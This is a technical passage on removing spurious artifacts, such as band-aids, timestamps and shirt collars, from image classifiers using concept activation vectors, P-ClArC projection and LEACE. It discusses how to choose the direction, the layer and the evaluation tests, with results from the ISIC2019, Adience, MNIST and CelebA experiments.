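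The choice of direction had little effect on accuracy for the natural band-aids in ISIC2019. On test images with pasted band-aids, VGG16 scored 75% before correction, 78% with the SVM filter and 79% with the pattern CAV. Artifact relevance fell from 51% to 46% with the filter and to 31% with the pattern CAV. For EfficientNet-B0, correcting with the pattern CAV lowered accuracy on these images from 82% to 79%. Pahde and colleagues attribute the small differences between directions partly to the band-aids having little effect on the uncorrected EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18.

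These experiments are indirect evidence for P-ClArC. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both need a direction that matches the artifact's shift, but only RR-ClArC lets the head adapt to the correction.

### Choosing the sample images

A difference of means includes every difference between the two groups of images, so the groups should differ only in the artifact. Suppose band-aids occur only beside moles, and one compares the band-aid images with clean images of every class. If moles make up a share *p* of the clean images, and the moles with band-aids otherwise resemble those without, the result is

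μ₊ − μ₋ = D + (1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)

Here *D* is the average shift caused by the band-aid, *m*₁ is the mean activation of clean moles, and *m*₂ is the mean for clean images of the other classes. The second term is part of the difference between moles and other lesions, which the classifier needs. Delzer and Bender therefore take both groups from the same class, for filters as well as patterns, so that the second term disappears.

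Even within one class, images with the artifact can differ from those without it in other ways. The ISIC patches came from a study of children, so moles with patches may also differ from other moles in features related to young skin. A direction estimated from these images could include those features.

Adding the artifact to clean images avoids this problem because both groups then contain the same lesions, and the difference of means is the average of the individual shifts. This is easy for FunnyBirds, where Bareeva and colleagues could render each scene with and without the object. For ISIC2019, they started from a rough filter CAV and used LRP heatmaps to locate the artifact in real images. They discarded the poor heatmaps by hand, cut out the highlighted regions and blended them into 1,000 clean images from the classes in which the artifact occurs.

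They compared CAVs estimated from these generated pairs with CAVs estimated from images already in the dataset. The table gives the average cosine with the true shift in each case.

| Network | Artifact | Pattern, generated pairs | Filter, generated pairs | Pattern, existing images | Filter, existing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18 | Reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
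| ResNet18 | Band-aid | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| ResNet18 | Skin marker | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.089 |
| VGG16 | Green box | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.119 |
| VGG16 | Reflection | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | Skin marker | 0.608 | 0.128 | 0.443 | 0.121 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Green box | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
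| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin marker | 0.440 | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

The pattern CAV was better aligned than the filter in all twelve cases with generated pairs, but with existing images it was less well aligned for all three natural artifacts in EfficientNet-B0. Its cosine for the band-aid in that model was −0.077 with existing images, so a projection would leave more than 99% of the shift's length. The generated pairs raised the cosine to 0.454, but a projection would still leave 89%.

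The comparison favours the generated pairs, because the "true" shifts also come from pasted artifacts. A pasted band-aid may have unnatural edges or cover part of the lesion, so the direction may suit real band-aids less well despite the high cosines. In the rendered scenes, too, the green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, so the measured shift includes the loss of the beak, though averaging over many pairs reduces this effect. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of clean images, because Bareeva and colleagues describe limiting clean images to the artifact's own classes only for the generated pairs.

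The average cosine of each generated pattern CAV is close to the highest that any single direction could reach, because the CAV is the average of the shifts it is compared with. A value of 0.406 for band-aids in ResNet18 therefore means that band-aids move the activation in quite different directions from image to image, which better estimation cannot fix. Bareeva and colleagues note that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to eliminate artifact relevance. They used generated pattern CAVs in all their correction experiments.

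### Features that accompany the artifact

Pasting is not always possible, and a direction estimated from existing images can encode whatever tends to appear with the artifact. A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrate this in *Probing the Probes* for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier to separate the first one's false positives from other images without the object.

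The second classifier was trained without the object but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.62, while the directions for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. The original classifiers had evidently learned a good deal about the objects' surroundings; for cars, visualisations showed roads and vegetation.

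Pattern CAVs did no better than filters when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, and that of filters fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Pattern CAVs for different objects also resembled each other more, with an average cosine of 0.21 compared with 0.09 for filters. Increasing the sample from 10 to 250 images per group improved the filters but not the pattern CAVs. A background feature that appears in 99 of 100 images with the object remains in the average however many images there are, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary in response to the exceptions.

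This is consistent with the alignment results of Pahde and colleagues, who added timestamps and brightness to the images artificially, so within the affected class these artifacts did not occur together with particular natural surroundings. A pattern CAV is robust to features that vary independently of the artifact, because these average out, but not to features that occur together with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that pattern CAVs could be useful for removing bias because they capture everything correlated with the concept. With P-ClArC, however, this may also remove evidence that the classifier needs.

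With masks that mark where the object is, one can instead train the direction to predict whether the object is present at each position of the feature map. These segmentation CAVs had the highest accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds, at 59%, but reached only 63% on the original images. Giving each channel the same weight at every position improved accuracy for every method tested, but it also made pattern CAVs for different objects more similar.

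Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They estimate directions for many labelled concepts together and penalise overlap between them. If the rows of a matrix *C* are the CAVs, each of length 1, then CCᵀ contains all their pairwise cosines. The method minimises

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV is the regression error of the pattern CAVs, and the second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. The weight α controls the trade-off. In a VGG16 trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions almost perpendicular without reducing how well they separated images with and without each attribute. With much larger values, the directions became perpendicular but no longer matched their concepts.

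They also tested the result with P-ClArC. They trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The ordinary pattern CAV for the timestamp includes about 0.4 times the shift caused by the box. Projecting it out slightly improved accuracy on test images with timestamps but sharply reduced it on clean images. The perpendicular version performed well on both.

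Timestamps also correlated with blond hair, and this is a more likely cause of the lost accuracy than overlap with the box direction alone, because the clean test images contained no boxes. Hair colour was one of the attributes that the method separated from the timestamp. Estimating the ordinary pattern CAV from blond images alone might have helped too, but the experiment did not test this.

The method can separate the artifact only from labeled concepts. If the artifact's true shift overlaps with a legitimate concept, making *v* perpendicular to that concept also moves it away from the true shift and leaves more of the artifact behind. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that a high-dimensional space has so many nearly perpendicular directions that the constraint means little unless one estimates many CAVs together.

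### Linear erasure

A theorem about removing concepts from activations gives another reason to prefer the difference of means. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the label. "Better" means a lower average error under any convex loss, such as the usual training objectives.

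P-ClArC with a pattern CAV meets this condition on the images used to estimate the CAV, because μ₊ and μ₋ differ only along *v* and the projection moves them to the same value in that direction. A filter CAV generally does not meet it. In the two-neuron example, projecting along the filter leaves the means at (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the head uses exactly this difference.

The condition is weaker than what P-ClArC imposes. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along *v*, whereas the theorem requires only equal averages. Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to find the correction that changes the activations least on average, which they call least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It rescales the activation space so that the variance is equal in all directions, projects out the concept there, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations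 has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(a) = a − [w · (a − ā) / (w · δ)] δ, with δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and w = Σ⁻¹δ

where *ā* is the mean activation of all images. The vector δ is the pattern, and *w* has the direction of the filter from an ordinary least-squares regression. LEACE thus measures how much of the artifact is present with the filter, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

In the two-neuron example, *w* has the direction (1, −1) and δ is (1, 0). With the clean reference in place of *ā*, LEACE subtracts *t*(1, 0) and leaves *s*(1, 1). The score becomes 2*s*, which includes the full contribution from darkness and none from the band-aid, whereas projecting along the pattern kept only *s*.

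This advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ. For a layer with 512 channels, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and artifact samples often contain only a few hundred images. With too few images, the estimated filter can fit accidental features of the sample. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that for each of their 148 objects, 100 training images were perfectly separable, but accuracy on new images was far from perfect.

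The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, so a deep model head may still detect the artifact from differences that leave the means equal, such as a wider spread of activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking pairs of images when the means are equal. It also distinguishes between erasing a concept from the whole dataset and erasing it within each class. If band-aids occur only beside moles, anything that identifies a mole also helps to predict a band-aid, so erasing band-aids from the whole dataset can remove evidence about the lesion. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, keeps the guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. Bareeva and colleagues say that R-ClArC could use LEACE instead of the projection, but they tested only the projection.

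## Choosing the layer

A direction *v* belongs to one layer, and an artifact that is easy to isolate at one layer can be nearly impossible to isolate at another. An artifact that always covers the same pixels is usually easiest to capture early in the network. A band-aid, which varies in position, shape and colour, is easier to capture later, once the network has built a representation that changes little with the band-aid's position.

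### Why depth matters

P-ClArC can also work on the input image by treating the pixel values as the activation. A single direction in pixel space describes a timestamp in a fixed corner well but a band-aid poorly, because a band-aid changes different pixels in each image.

Suppose a patch appears equally often at *N* places that do not overlap, and each time shifts the pixel values by a vector of length *L*. Shifts at different places involve different pixels, so they are perpendicular. Their average, which is what a pattern CAV estimates, has length L/√N, and its cosine with each individual shift is

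c = (L²/N) / (L · L/√N) = 1/√N

With *N* = 49 possible places, the cosine is 1/7, or about 0.14, and the projection leaves 99% of the shift's length. In a layer where the same neurons respond to the patch wherever it is, *N* is effectively 1.

Pahde and colleagues take each channel's maximum over the grid, which removes most of the dependence on position at any convolutional layer. This doesn't help with changes in shape or colour. Handling those changes requires features that only later layers compute.

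Simple artifacts, such as a thin border, are harder to separate from the rest of the picture in deeper layers, because successive layers discard exact positions and combine neighbouring details. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues describe the usual expectation that networks learn colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts, including the band-aid, closer to the output.

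Anders and colleagues saw signs of this while searching ImageNet for artifacts. They applied SpRAy at several layers of a VGG16 network and scored how clearly the clusters separated. For laptops and mountain bikes, the score was highest at the input, where the most distinctive clusters showed the same digitally rendered lid for laptops and a grey border with a watermark for mountain bikes. For swimming trunks, where the artifact was a bare upper body, the score peaked at layer 4.

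A simple artifact can appear in different pixels from image to image. In another test, the researchers tinted a fifth of the images of one handwritten digit. Tinting a white digit blue lowers its red and green values, and a CAV fitted to the raw pixels relied mainly on those two colour channels. It captured the tint more precisely than a CAV fitted after the first convolutional layer. As a control, the researchers projected along random directions, which lowered accuracy considerably.

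### Laptop lids and mannequin heads

The first tests of P-ClArC on photographs used VGG16, with the projection at layer 0 (the input), 4 or 10 of the convolutional part. For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues took a publicly available trained network and evaluated each correction on 100 classes, including the one with the artifact.

They first added the CAV to the activations of all the images and looked at the class scores. To make the scores comparable across images, they divided each image's scores by its largest absolute score. One artifact was the mannequin head that often appears in pictures of a stole, a long scarf. At layer 4, adding the CAV lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. With the projection, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11. The recovery is weak evidence because the projection cancels anything added along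 *v*, whatever *v* encodes. On unaltered images, the projection changed the average scores by at most 0.03.

To find out what the CAVs encoded, the researchers computed two heatmaps for each of three example images per artifact. One starts LRP from the output of the CAV's linear classifier instead of a class score, and so marks the pixels that indicate the artifact. The other is the difference between the network's ordinary heatmaps with and without the projection. They compared layers 4 and 10:

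| Artifact | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop lid | CAV marks the lid's outline; the outline loses relevance | CAV marks only the corners; the picture printed on the lid also loses relevance |
| Border around mountain bikes | More precise | Less precise |
| Mannequin head with a stole | CAV marks both the head and the stole | CAV marks almost only the head |
| Bare upper body with swimming trunks | CAV heatmap is diffuse | CAV marks the upper body; the trunks gain relevance |

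The results fit the expectation, since the lid and the border look much the same in every affected image, while heads and bodies vary. However, the best layer for the lid was layer 4, deeper than the input, which SpRAy had suggested. The best layer for the mannequin head also differed between the scores and the heatmaps. Adding the CAV at layer 4 raised the score for "stole" above that of the true class, but adding it at layer 10, where the heatmaps were most precise, did not.

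The augmentative version of class artifact compensation, which retrains the layers after the chosen one, gave similar results. It worked best at the input for the outlines of jigsaw puzzle pieces and at layer 10 for the mannequin head. It did not fully remove the relevance of a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a kind of small flute. The researchers suspected that the pattern varied too much between images, or that their examples did not define it precisely enough.

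All these CAVs were filter CAVs, which often diverge from the artifact's true direction. A poor result at one layer may therefore come from a poor estimate of that direction rather than the layer, and a pattern CAV might have worked better there.

### Rounded corners and a blue stole

Some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, a very simple artifact. Anders and colleagues found that the CAV heatmaps marked the corners at both layer 4 and layer 10. At layer 4, the projection reduced the corners' relevance as intended. But at layer 10, the blue stole in the picture lost most of the relevance, and the corners gained some.

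Every picture with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. The two sets of examples therefore differed in the corners, the person and the garment, and the labels did not indicate which was the artifact. The early layer isolated the simple part of this difference, while the later layer isolated the complex part. Since the stole is the object the network should recognise, the correction at layer 10 removed valid evidence.

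Choosing layer 4 avoids the worst of this, but the underlying problem is in the examples. Rounding the corners of other pictures would be easy and would give pairs that differ only in the corners. The case also shows that a CAV heatmap can look right while the projection suppresses something else, so the difference heatmap is worth computing too.

### Band-aids in ISIC2019

For skin lesions, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet for 100 epochs on ISIC2019. It reached 82.15% accuracy on a held-out tenth of the images. They then fitted a CAV for the colourful band-aids at each of the three layers.

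The table shows average predicted probabilities before adding the CAV to every image, after adding it, and then with the projection in place. The averages cover the whole training set because the official test images had no labels. The two columns can add up to more than 1 because the true class is often "mole".

| Condition | True class | Mole |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| CAV added at layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
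| The same, with projection | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| CAV added at layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| CAV added at layer 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A direction that encodes band-aids should make "mole" more likely. At layer 0, the CAV fitted to raw pixels lowered that probability to zero, so it evidently encoded something else. The projection still restored most of the original probabilities there, so this recovery is weak evidence that a CAV encodes band-aids.

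Layers 4 and 10 look almost equally good in the table, but their heatmaps differ. At layer 4, the CAV's relevance was diffuse and fell partly on the mole, so the projection often reduced the relevance of the mole as well as the band-aids. At layer 10, the CAV's relevance fell precisely on the band-aids, while the mole was neutral or even counted as evidence against a band-aid. Projecting at this layer reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the moles.

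The preference for layer 10 rests mainly on heatmaps of three images, all of moles with band-aids, so they don't show what the projection does to a melanoma. Later experiments measured the projection's effect on accuracy for images with and without artifacts.

### Shirt collars in Adience

The results were more mixed for Adience, the dataset of faces in which shirt collars mostly appear on men. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG16 to predict gender, which it did with 94.02% accuracy, and fitted the CAV to male faces with and without collars.

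Adding the CAV to the raw pixels again had the wrong effect, lowering the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.32. Adding it at layer 10 raised this probability to 0.94. The projection then raised the average probability of "female" from 0.06 to 0.60, above its original 0.49. The researchers suggest that either the network relied heavily on collars or the CAV also encoded other features that men with collars tend to share. The heatmaps support the second explanation, since uncovered ears lost relevance along with the collars.

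They also counted how often the projection changed the network's predictions on the test faces:

| Layer | Errors on men corrected | Correct predictions for men lost | Errors on women corrected | Correct predictions for women lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

At every layer, the projection flipped a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions, but overall accuracy fell because the network made few errors to begin with. It was right on 94.02% of predictions and wrong on 5.98%, or about 16 correct predictions for every error, so accuracy improves only if errors flip at more than about 16 times the rate of correct predictions.

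For example, suppose the network classifies 5,000 men and 5,000 women and gets 299 of each wrong. Projecting at layer 10 corrects about 25 errors on men and 9 on women, but turns about 19 correct predictions for men and 42 for women into errors. The net loss is 27 correct predictions, which lowers accuracy from 94.0% to about 93.7%.

A high correction rate is not evidence of a good direction either. Projection at layer 0 corrected the largest share of errors, even though the CAV there did not encode collars at all. A network's confidence is often low on the images it misclassifies, so almost any disturbance will correct some of them.

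In the illustration, 67 faces change to "male" and only 28 to "female". Suppressing evidence for "male" should shift predictions toward "female", as it did for the average probabilities in the earlier test. The clean reference may be the cause if it came from men without collars, as the method prescribes. The projection would then set every woman's activation along *v* to the value typical of these men. If *v* also encodes other male features, this would raise the model head's output for "male" on some women.

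### Applying a CAV to another class

The heatmaps for women show more directly how the CAV failed outside the class it came from. On women with collars, it located the collar less precisely than on men, and the projection did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance. In one example, the collar became more relevant, while the eyes and hairline became less relevant. In a picture without a collar, the CAV responded to the outline of long hair. After the projection, the network correctly classified one woman it had previously classified as male, but the projection had suppressed her pearl necklace as if it were a collar.

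The linear classifier behind this CAV was trained only on men, with and without collars. Few of them would have had long hair or necklaces, so training gave little basis for distinguishing these features from collars. Anders and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples rather than the projection. They suspect the same cause for the uneven results on tinted digits, where they also fitted each CAV to one class and applied it to all ten.

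A direction fitted to men may not match the shift that a collar causes in a woman's activation. But fitting the CAV within one class, as Delzer and Bender also do, keeps gender out of the direction.

The failure matters most when the artifact points to the wrong class, as with a collar on a woman or a band-aid beside a melanoma, because these images most need the correction. A collar on a man does little harm, since it points to the right answer. The harmful combinations are rare or missing in the data, but adding the artifact to images of the other classes can supply them. Another option is to fit a separate direction within each class and average the directions, provided that every class has enough examples.

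### Later comparisons of layers

Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 because it is the most likely to represent concepts separately. Their artifacts included brighter X-rays, a timestamp, and a barely visible message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values. In VGG16, the pattern CAV had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average shift that each of these artifacts caused, while filter CAVs stayed below 0.6. So even a pixel-level artifact can have a consistent direction in a late layer.

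For each of the three artifacts, the heatmaps from the filter and pattern CAVs highlighted the artifact about equally well, despite the large difference in the CAVs' cosines. A diffuse heatmap is therefore a good reason to reject a layer, but the projection may remove little of the artifact even when the heatmap is precise.

Delzer and Bender made the most detailed comparison, testing the projection at 13 positions in ResNet18, from the input (0) to the penultimate layer (12). They averaged the accuracies on four groups of images, one for each combination of class and artifact label. They also fine-tuned the model head after inserting the projection so that the head could adapt, a step that plain P-ClArC doesn't include.

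In Squares, a dataset of synthetic images, the network should judge the brightness of a small square but learns to use the background's brightness instead. The projection worked best at layer 1, right after the first convolution, as one would expect for such a simple artifact.

In the other dataset, CelebA, the network had to recognise blond hair but learned to use gender instead. The best results came from layer 4 in one version of the dataset and layer 6 in the other, the first and third of the network's eight residual blocks. The researchers had expected a deep layer to work best, because gender shows in many features, such as beards, hairstyles and make-up, but accuracy was poor at the deepest layers in both versions. This may be because activations near the output mostly reflect the predicted class, so a direction for gender overlaps with the direction for blond hair. The two versions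 differed only in how gender correlated with hair colour, so the best layer can change even when the images and the artifact are of the same kind.

The best layer for finding an artifact may not be the best for removing it. For Squares, SpRAy produced clearer clusters at layer 6 than at layer 12, but projection was most effective at layer 1.

Delzer and Bender conclude that educated guesses about the layer are unreliable and that every layer has to be tried. Their search still missed the best layer on one version of the CelebA data. They chose the layer by accuracy on the validation images, which peaked at layer 1, but accuracy on the test images peaked at layer 6. The smallest group had only two validation images, so a single lucky prediction could raise that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

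### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines the checks from these studies. It is fast enough to repeat at many layers, since Delzer and Bender computed a pattern CAV in seconds.

1. List the positions where the whole activation passes through one point. In a ResNet, this means the end of each residual block, after the skip connection has rejoined the main path. Layer numbers do not carry over between networks: layer 4 in Delzer and Bender's ResNet18 is a whole residual block, which contains two convolutions.
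2. Test all these positions if possible. Otherwise, include at least an early, a middle and a late one, with the last convolutional layer among them. For a tint, a border or a fixed watermark, add more early layers. For an object that moves or changes shape, add more middle and late ones.
3. Estimate *v* and the clean reference separately at each position, using the same images throughout. For an artifact that can appear anywhere, try pooling each channel over the grid. Delzer and Bender mostly got slightly better results without pooling, so compare the two.
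4. If it is possible to add the artifact to clean images, do so for every class and measure the cosine between *v* and the resulting shifts. Reject layers with low cosines, and check each class separately. A timestamp on a dark background may barely change the activation, as Dreyer and colleagues observed, so look at the images behind very low values before rejecting a layer because of them.
5. Compute CAV heatmaps and difference heatmaps for a few dozen images, including some from classes that rarely contain the artifact. Reject a layer if the lesion, or whatever else the network should use, loses relevance along with the artifact. For an artifact with no definite location, rely on the cosines instead.
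6. Insert the projection at each remaining layer and measure accuracy on held-out images, separately for each class with and without the artifact. If a group has only a handful of real images, add the artifact to clean ones to enlarge it.
7. Choose the layer at which the artifact affects predictions least without an unacceptable loss of clean accuracy. Then measure both again on images that played no part in the choice, because the winning layer's validation accuracy is likely to be too optimistic.

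## Checking that the artifact is suppressed

After applying the projection, one has to test whether the artifact still affects predictions. Two natural tests give a good result for any direction *v*, even a random one, because they represent the artifact by the same vector that the projection removes.

### Adding the CAV to the activations

One such test adds a multiple of the CAV to every activation, as a substitute for the artifact, and checks whether the projection restores the predictions. Let *c* be any number. Since *v* has length 1, the addition raises the value along *v* by exactly *c*, so

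h(a + cv) = a + cv − (v · a + c − v · z) v = a − (v · a − v · z) v = h(a)

The projection cancels the added amount. In the two-neuron example, it turns the band-aid photograph's activation (4, 5) into (1.48, 1.64). Adding 5*v* first gives (7, 9), which the projection also turns into (1.48, 1.64). The corrected network therefore performs exactly as well with the addition as without it, whatever *v* encodes. The joint formula for several artifacts also cancels any combination of their directions.

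Anders and colleagues wrote that counteracting the added CAV is not sufficient evidence that the artifact is suppressed, since the projection uses the same CAV. They therefore added heatmap checks.

Their test may not have been a pure addition, however. They speak of "adding" the CAV, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the procedure as mixing the activation and the CAV in equal parts. Write *a*⊥ for the part of *a* perpendicular to *v*. Then

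h(a) = a⊥ + (v · z) v

h(½a + ½cv) = ½a⊥ + (v · z) v

With mixing, the projection still restores the value along *v* exactly, but the rest of the activation stays at half strength, so recovery is no longer exact. It still does not depend on *c*.

The results for shirt collars in Adience suggest that they did mix. With pure addition, the projection would give unaltered faces the same average probability of "female" as altered ones, 0.60 at layer 10, up from 0.49 without the projection. But the projection alone changed only about 1% of predictions, more of them to "male" than to "female". Halving the rest of the activation may explain part of the shift that the researchers attributed to the CAV.

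### Testing sensitivity along the CAV

TCAV, the sensitivity test that Kim and colleagues introduced together with CAVs, has the same weakness. If *f* is the model head's score for a class, the corrected score is g(a) = f(h(a)). Moving *a* along *v* leaves h(a) unchanged, so the derivative of *g* along *v* is zero. The chain rule gives the same result:

∇g(a) = (I − v vᵀ) ∇f(h(a))

This gradient is perpendicular to *v*, however much of the artifact remains.

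The TCAV score is even harder to interpret. Pahde and colleagues define it as the share of artifact images with a positive derivative, where 0.5 indicates no influence. If every derivative is exactly zero, none is positive and the score is 0, which normally means the artifact consistently lowers the class score. In practice, rounding errors make some derivatives slightly positive and others slightly negative, so the score can take almost any value.

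### Pasting the artifact into images

A more informative test adds an artifact, such as a band-aid, to clean images and runs the versions with and without it through both the original and the corrected network. If the correction works, the band-aid should change far fewer predictions in the corrected network.

Bareeva and colleagues cut the artifacts out of real images with heatmaps. If *m* is the heatmap's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, the new pixel is

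*m* × artifact image + (1 − *m*) × clean image

The edges therefore blend gradually.

Accuracy on the pasted images reflects both errors caused by the artifact and errors the network would make anyway. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) isolate the errors caused by the artifact with the conflict shortcut rate, which is the share of images the network assigns to the artifact's class among those where the artifact points to the wrong class. For band-aids, it is the share of melanomas with a band-aid that the network classifies as moles. This rate should be compared with the share of the same melanomas that the network classifies as moles when the band-aid is absent.

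The original network needs testing too, because it may never have relied on the artifact. Anders and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. All ten networks were 98% to 99% accurate on uncoloured images. When the researchers coloured every test image, accuracy fell below 30% for five of the networks, but those trained with coloured 2s or 4s had barely learned to use the colour. A correction to those two networks would have seemed to work even if it did nothing.

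A pasted object can also change a prediction by covering something useful, as the green box does when it hides a bird's beak. Pasting a neutral patch of the same shape shows how much of the change comes from covering alone. The cut-outs used for testing are best kept separate from those used to estimate *v*. Images with real artifacts are a useful supplement, but there are often too few of them, or they all come from one class.

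### Coloured digits and random directions

Anders and colleagues ran a test of this kind for P-ClArC on MNIST, adding the colour to the images rather than to the activations. They coloured none, half or all of the test images and projected either at the input or after the first convolutional layer. The corrected networks did better than the originals on the coloured test sets, but their accuracy still fell slightly as the share of coloured images grew, so the projection had not removed all of the colour's effect.

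Projecting out random directions as a control lowered accuracy considerably even on uncoloured images, so the benefit depended on which direction was projected out.

This drop is surprisingly large. In a space with *m* dimensions, projecting along a random direction of length 1 removes on average only 1/*m* of the squared distance between *a* and *z*. A colour image of 28×28 pixels has 2,352 values, so the projection should remove about 0.04% and have almost no effect. Perhaps the random vectors did not have length 1, or perhaps all their entries were positive, so that projecting along them removed much of the overall brightness. Either way, it is easy to outperform a control that damages the network this badly.

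Shuffling the artifact labels and estimating *v* again, with the same images and method, gives a stricter control. The resulting directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so projecting along them changes the activations more than projecting along a random direction. One can repeat this a hundred times and check that the real *v* reduces the artifact's effect more than nearly all the directions estimated from shuffled labels.

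### Measuring artifact relevance

Artifact relevance shows whether the corrected network's heatmaps still highlight the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues compute it as

Σ |Rᵢ| over the artifact's pixels / Σ |Rᵢ| over all pixels

Because of the absolute values, evidence against the predicted class counts as much as evidence for it. Zero is not a realistic target, because if a band-aid covers 10% of the image and relevance is spread evenly, the band-aid receives 10% of the relevance even though the network relies on it no more than on the rest of the image.

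The result also depends on the mask that marks the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues made their ISIC2019 masks by keeping all pixels whose heatmap value was above a fixed threshold. Pahde and colleagues warn that evaluation with estimated masks is prone to error.

A prediction can still depend on the artifact when the artifact's share of the relevance is low. Suppose the relevance for "mole" is +2 on the band-aid, and +8.5 and −9.5 on different parts of the lesion. The band-aid has 2 of the 20 units of absolute relevance, or 10%. But the total is +1 with the band-aid and −1 without it, so if a positive total means "mole", the prediction still depends on the band-aid. The share can also fall only because relevance elsewhere has grown.

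Bareeva and colleagues found that in a VGG16 with the green-box backdoor, P-ClArC roughly halved artifact relevance, from 22.7% to 11.8%, but accuracy on images with the box fell from 27.3% to zero.

### Sensitivity to the artifact's own shift

Replacing *v* with the shift that the artifact actually causes makes TCAV informative again. Pahde and colleagues took the derivative along each image's own shift *d* and used this ground-truth TCAV to check models they had corrected by further training.

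For P-ClArC, it tests exactly what the projection leaves behind. Inserting the corrected gradient from above gives

∇g(a) · d = ∇f(h(a)) · (d − (v · d)v) = ∇f(h(a)) · r

where *r* is the remainder of the artifact's shift. The result is zero if *v* matches the shift or if the head does not respond to the remainder. With a linear head, it equals the change in score that pasting the artifact causes. With a nonlinear head, it describes only very small steps, so a large shift may have a different effect.

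The ground-truth TCAV score counts only the signs of these derivatives, so it can miss a real improvement. If a network comes to respond half as strongly to every timestamp, its score stays the same. When Pahde and colleagues corrected an EfficientNet-B0 for timestamps, accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 55% to 61%, but the score's distance from 0.5 hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.38. The average magnitude of the derivatives is worth reporting too. It also helps avoid mistaking a score near 0.5 for suppression when large positive and negative effects occur in equal numbers.

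### What the CAV responds to

If the artifact still affects predictions, or predictions on clean images get worse, the next step is to examine *v*. The CAV heatmaps of Anders and colleagues show which pixels raise the value along *v*, but even a precise heatmap does not show how much of the artifact the projection removes. For a pattern CAV, one can compute the heatmap by starting LRP from *v* · *a* instead of the classifier's output.

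Another check is to rank clean images by *v* · *a* and look at the highest-ranked ones. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean skin images with high values for the reflection CAV showed pale skin or white patches. These features may matter for the diagnosis, and the projection suppresses them along with the reflections.

Pahde and colleagues also multiply each entry of *v* by the corresponding entry of the head's gradient and display the products as a map. On the uncorrected network, the map shows where the measured sensitivity comes from. For one bird class, the map for a filter CAV in VGG16 was positive in some places, but negative noise elsewhere made the total sensitivity negative, even though the wings were the only valid evidence for the class.

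### Accuracy on clean images

Accuracy on the ordinary test set is ambiguous. Anders and colleagues expect it to fall when a correction succeeds, because the network can no longer use the artifact. Per-class accuracy on clean images shows more clearly whether the projection has damaged valid features.

A made-up example shows why the separate figures matter. A test set has 900 clean moles and 100 clean melanomas, plus 50 moles with natural band-aids. The researchers also paste band-aids onto the 100 melanomas. A working model classifies 850 of the clean moles and 70 of the clean melanomas correctly. Each of two broken models gives the same answer for every image.

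| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean macro F1 | Moles with band-aids | Melanomas with pasted band-aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | 92% | 80% | 94% | 65% |
| Always "mole" | 90% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "melanoma" | 10% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

Each broken model scores perfectly on one set of artifact images. The model that always answers "mole" misses every cancer, but its clean accuracy is still only two points below the working model's.

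Macro F1 exposes it. The F1 score of a class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

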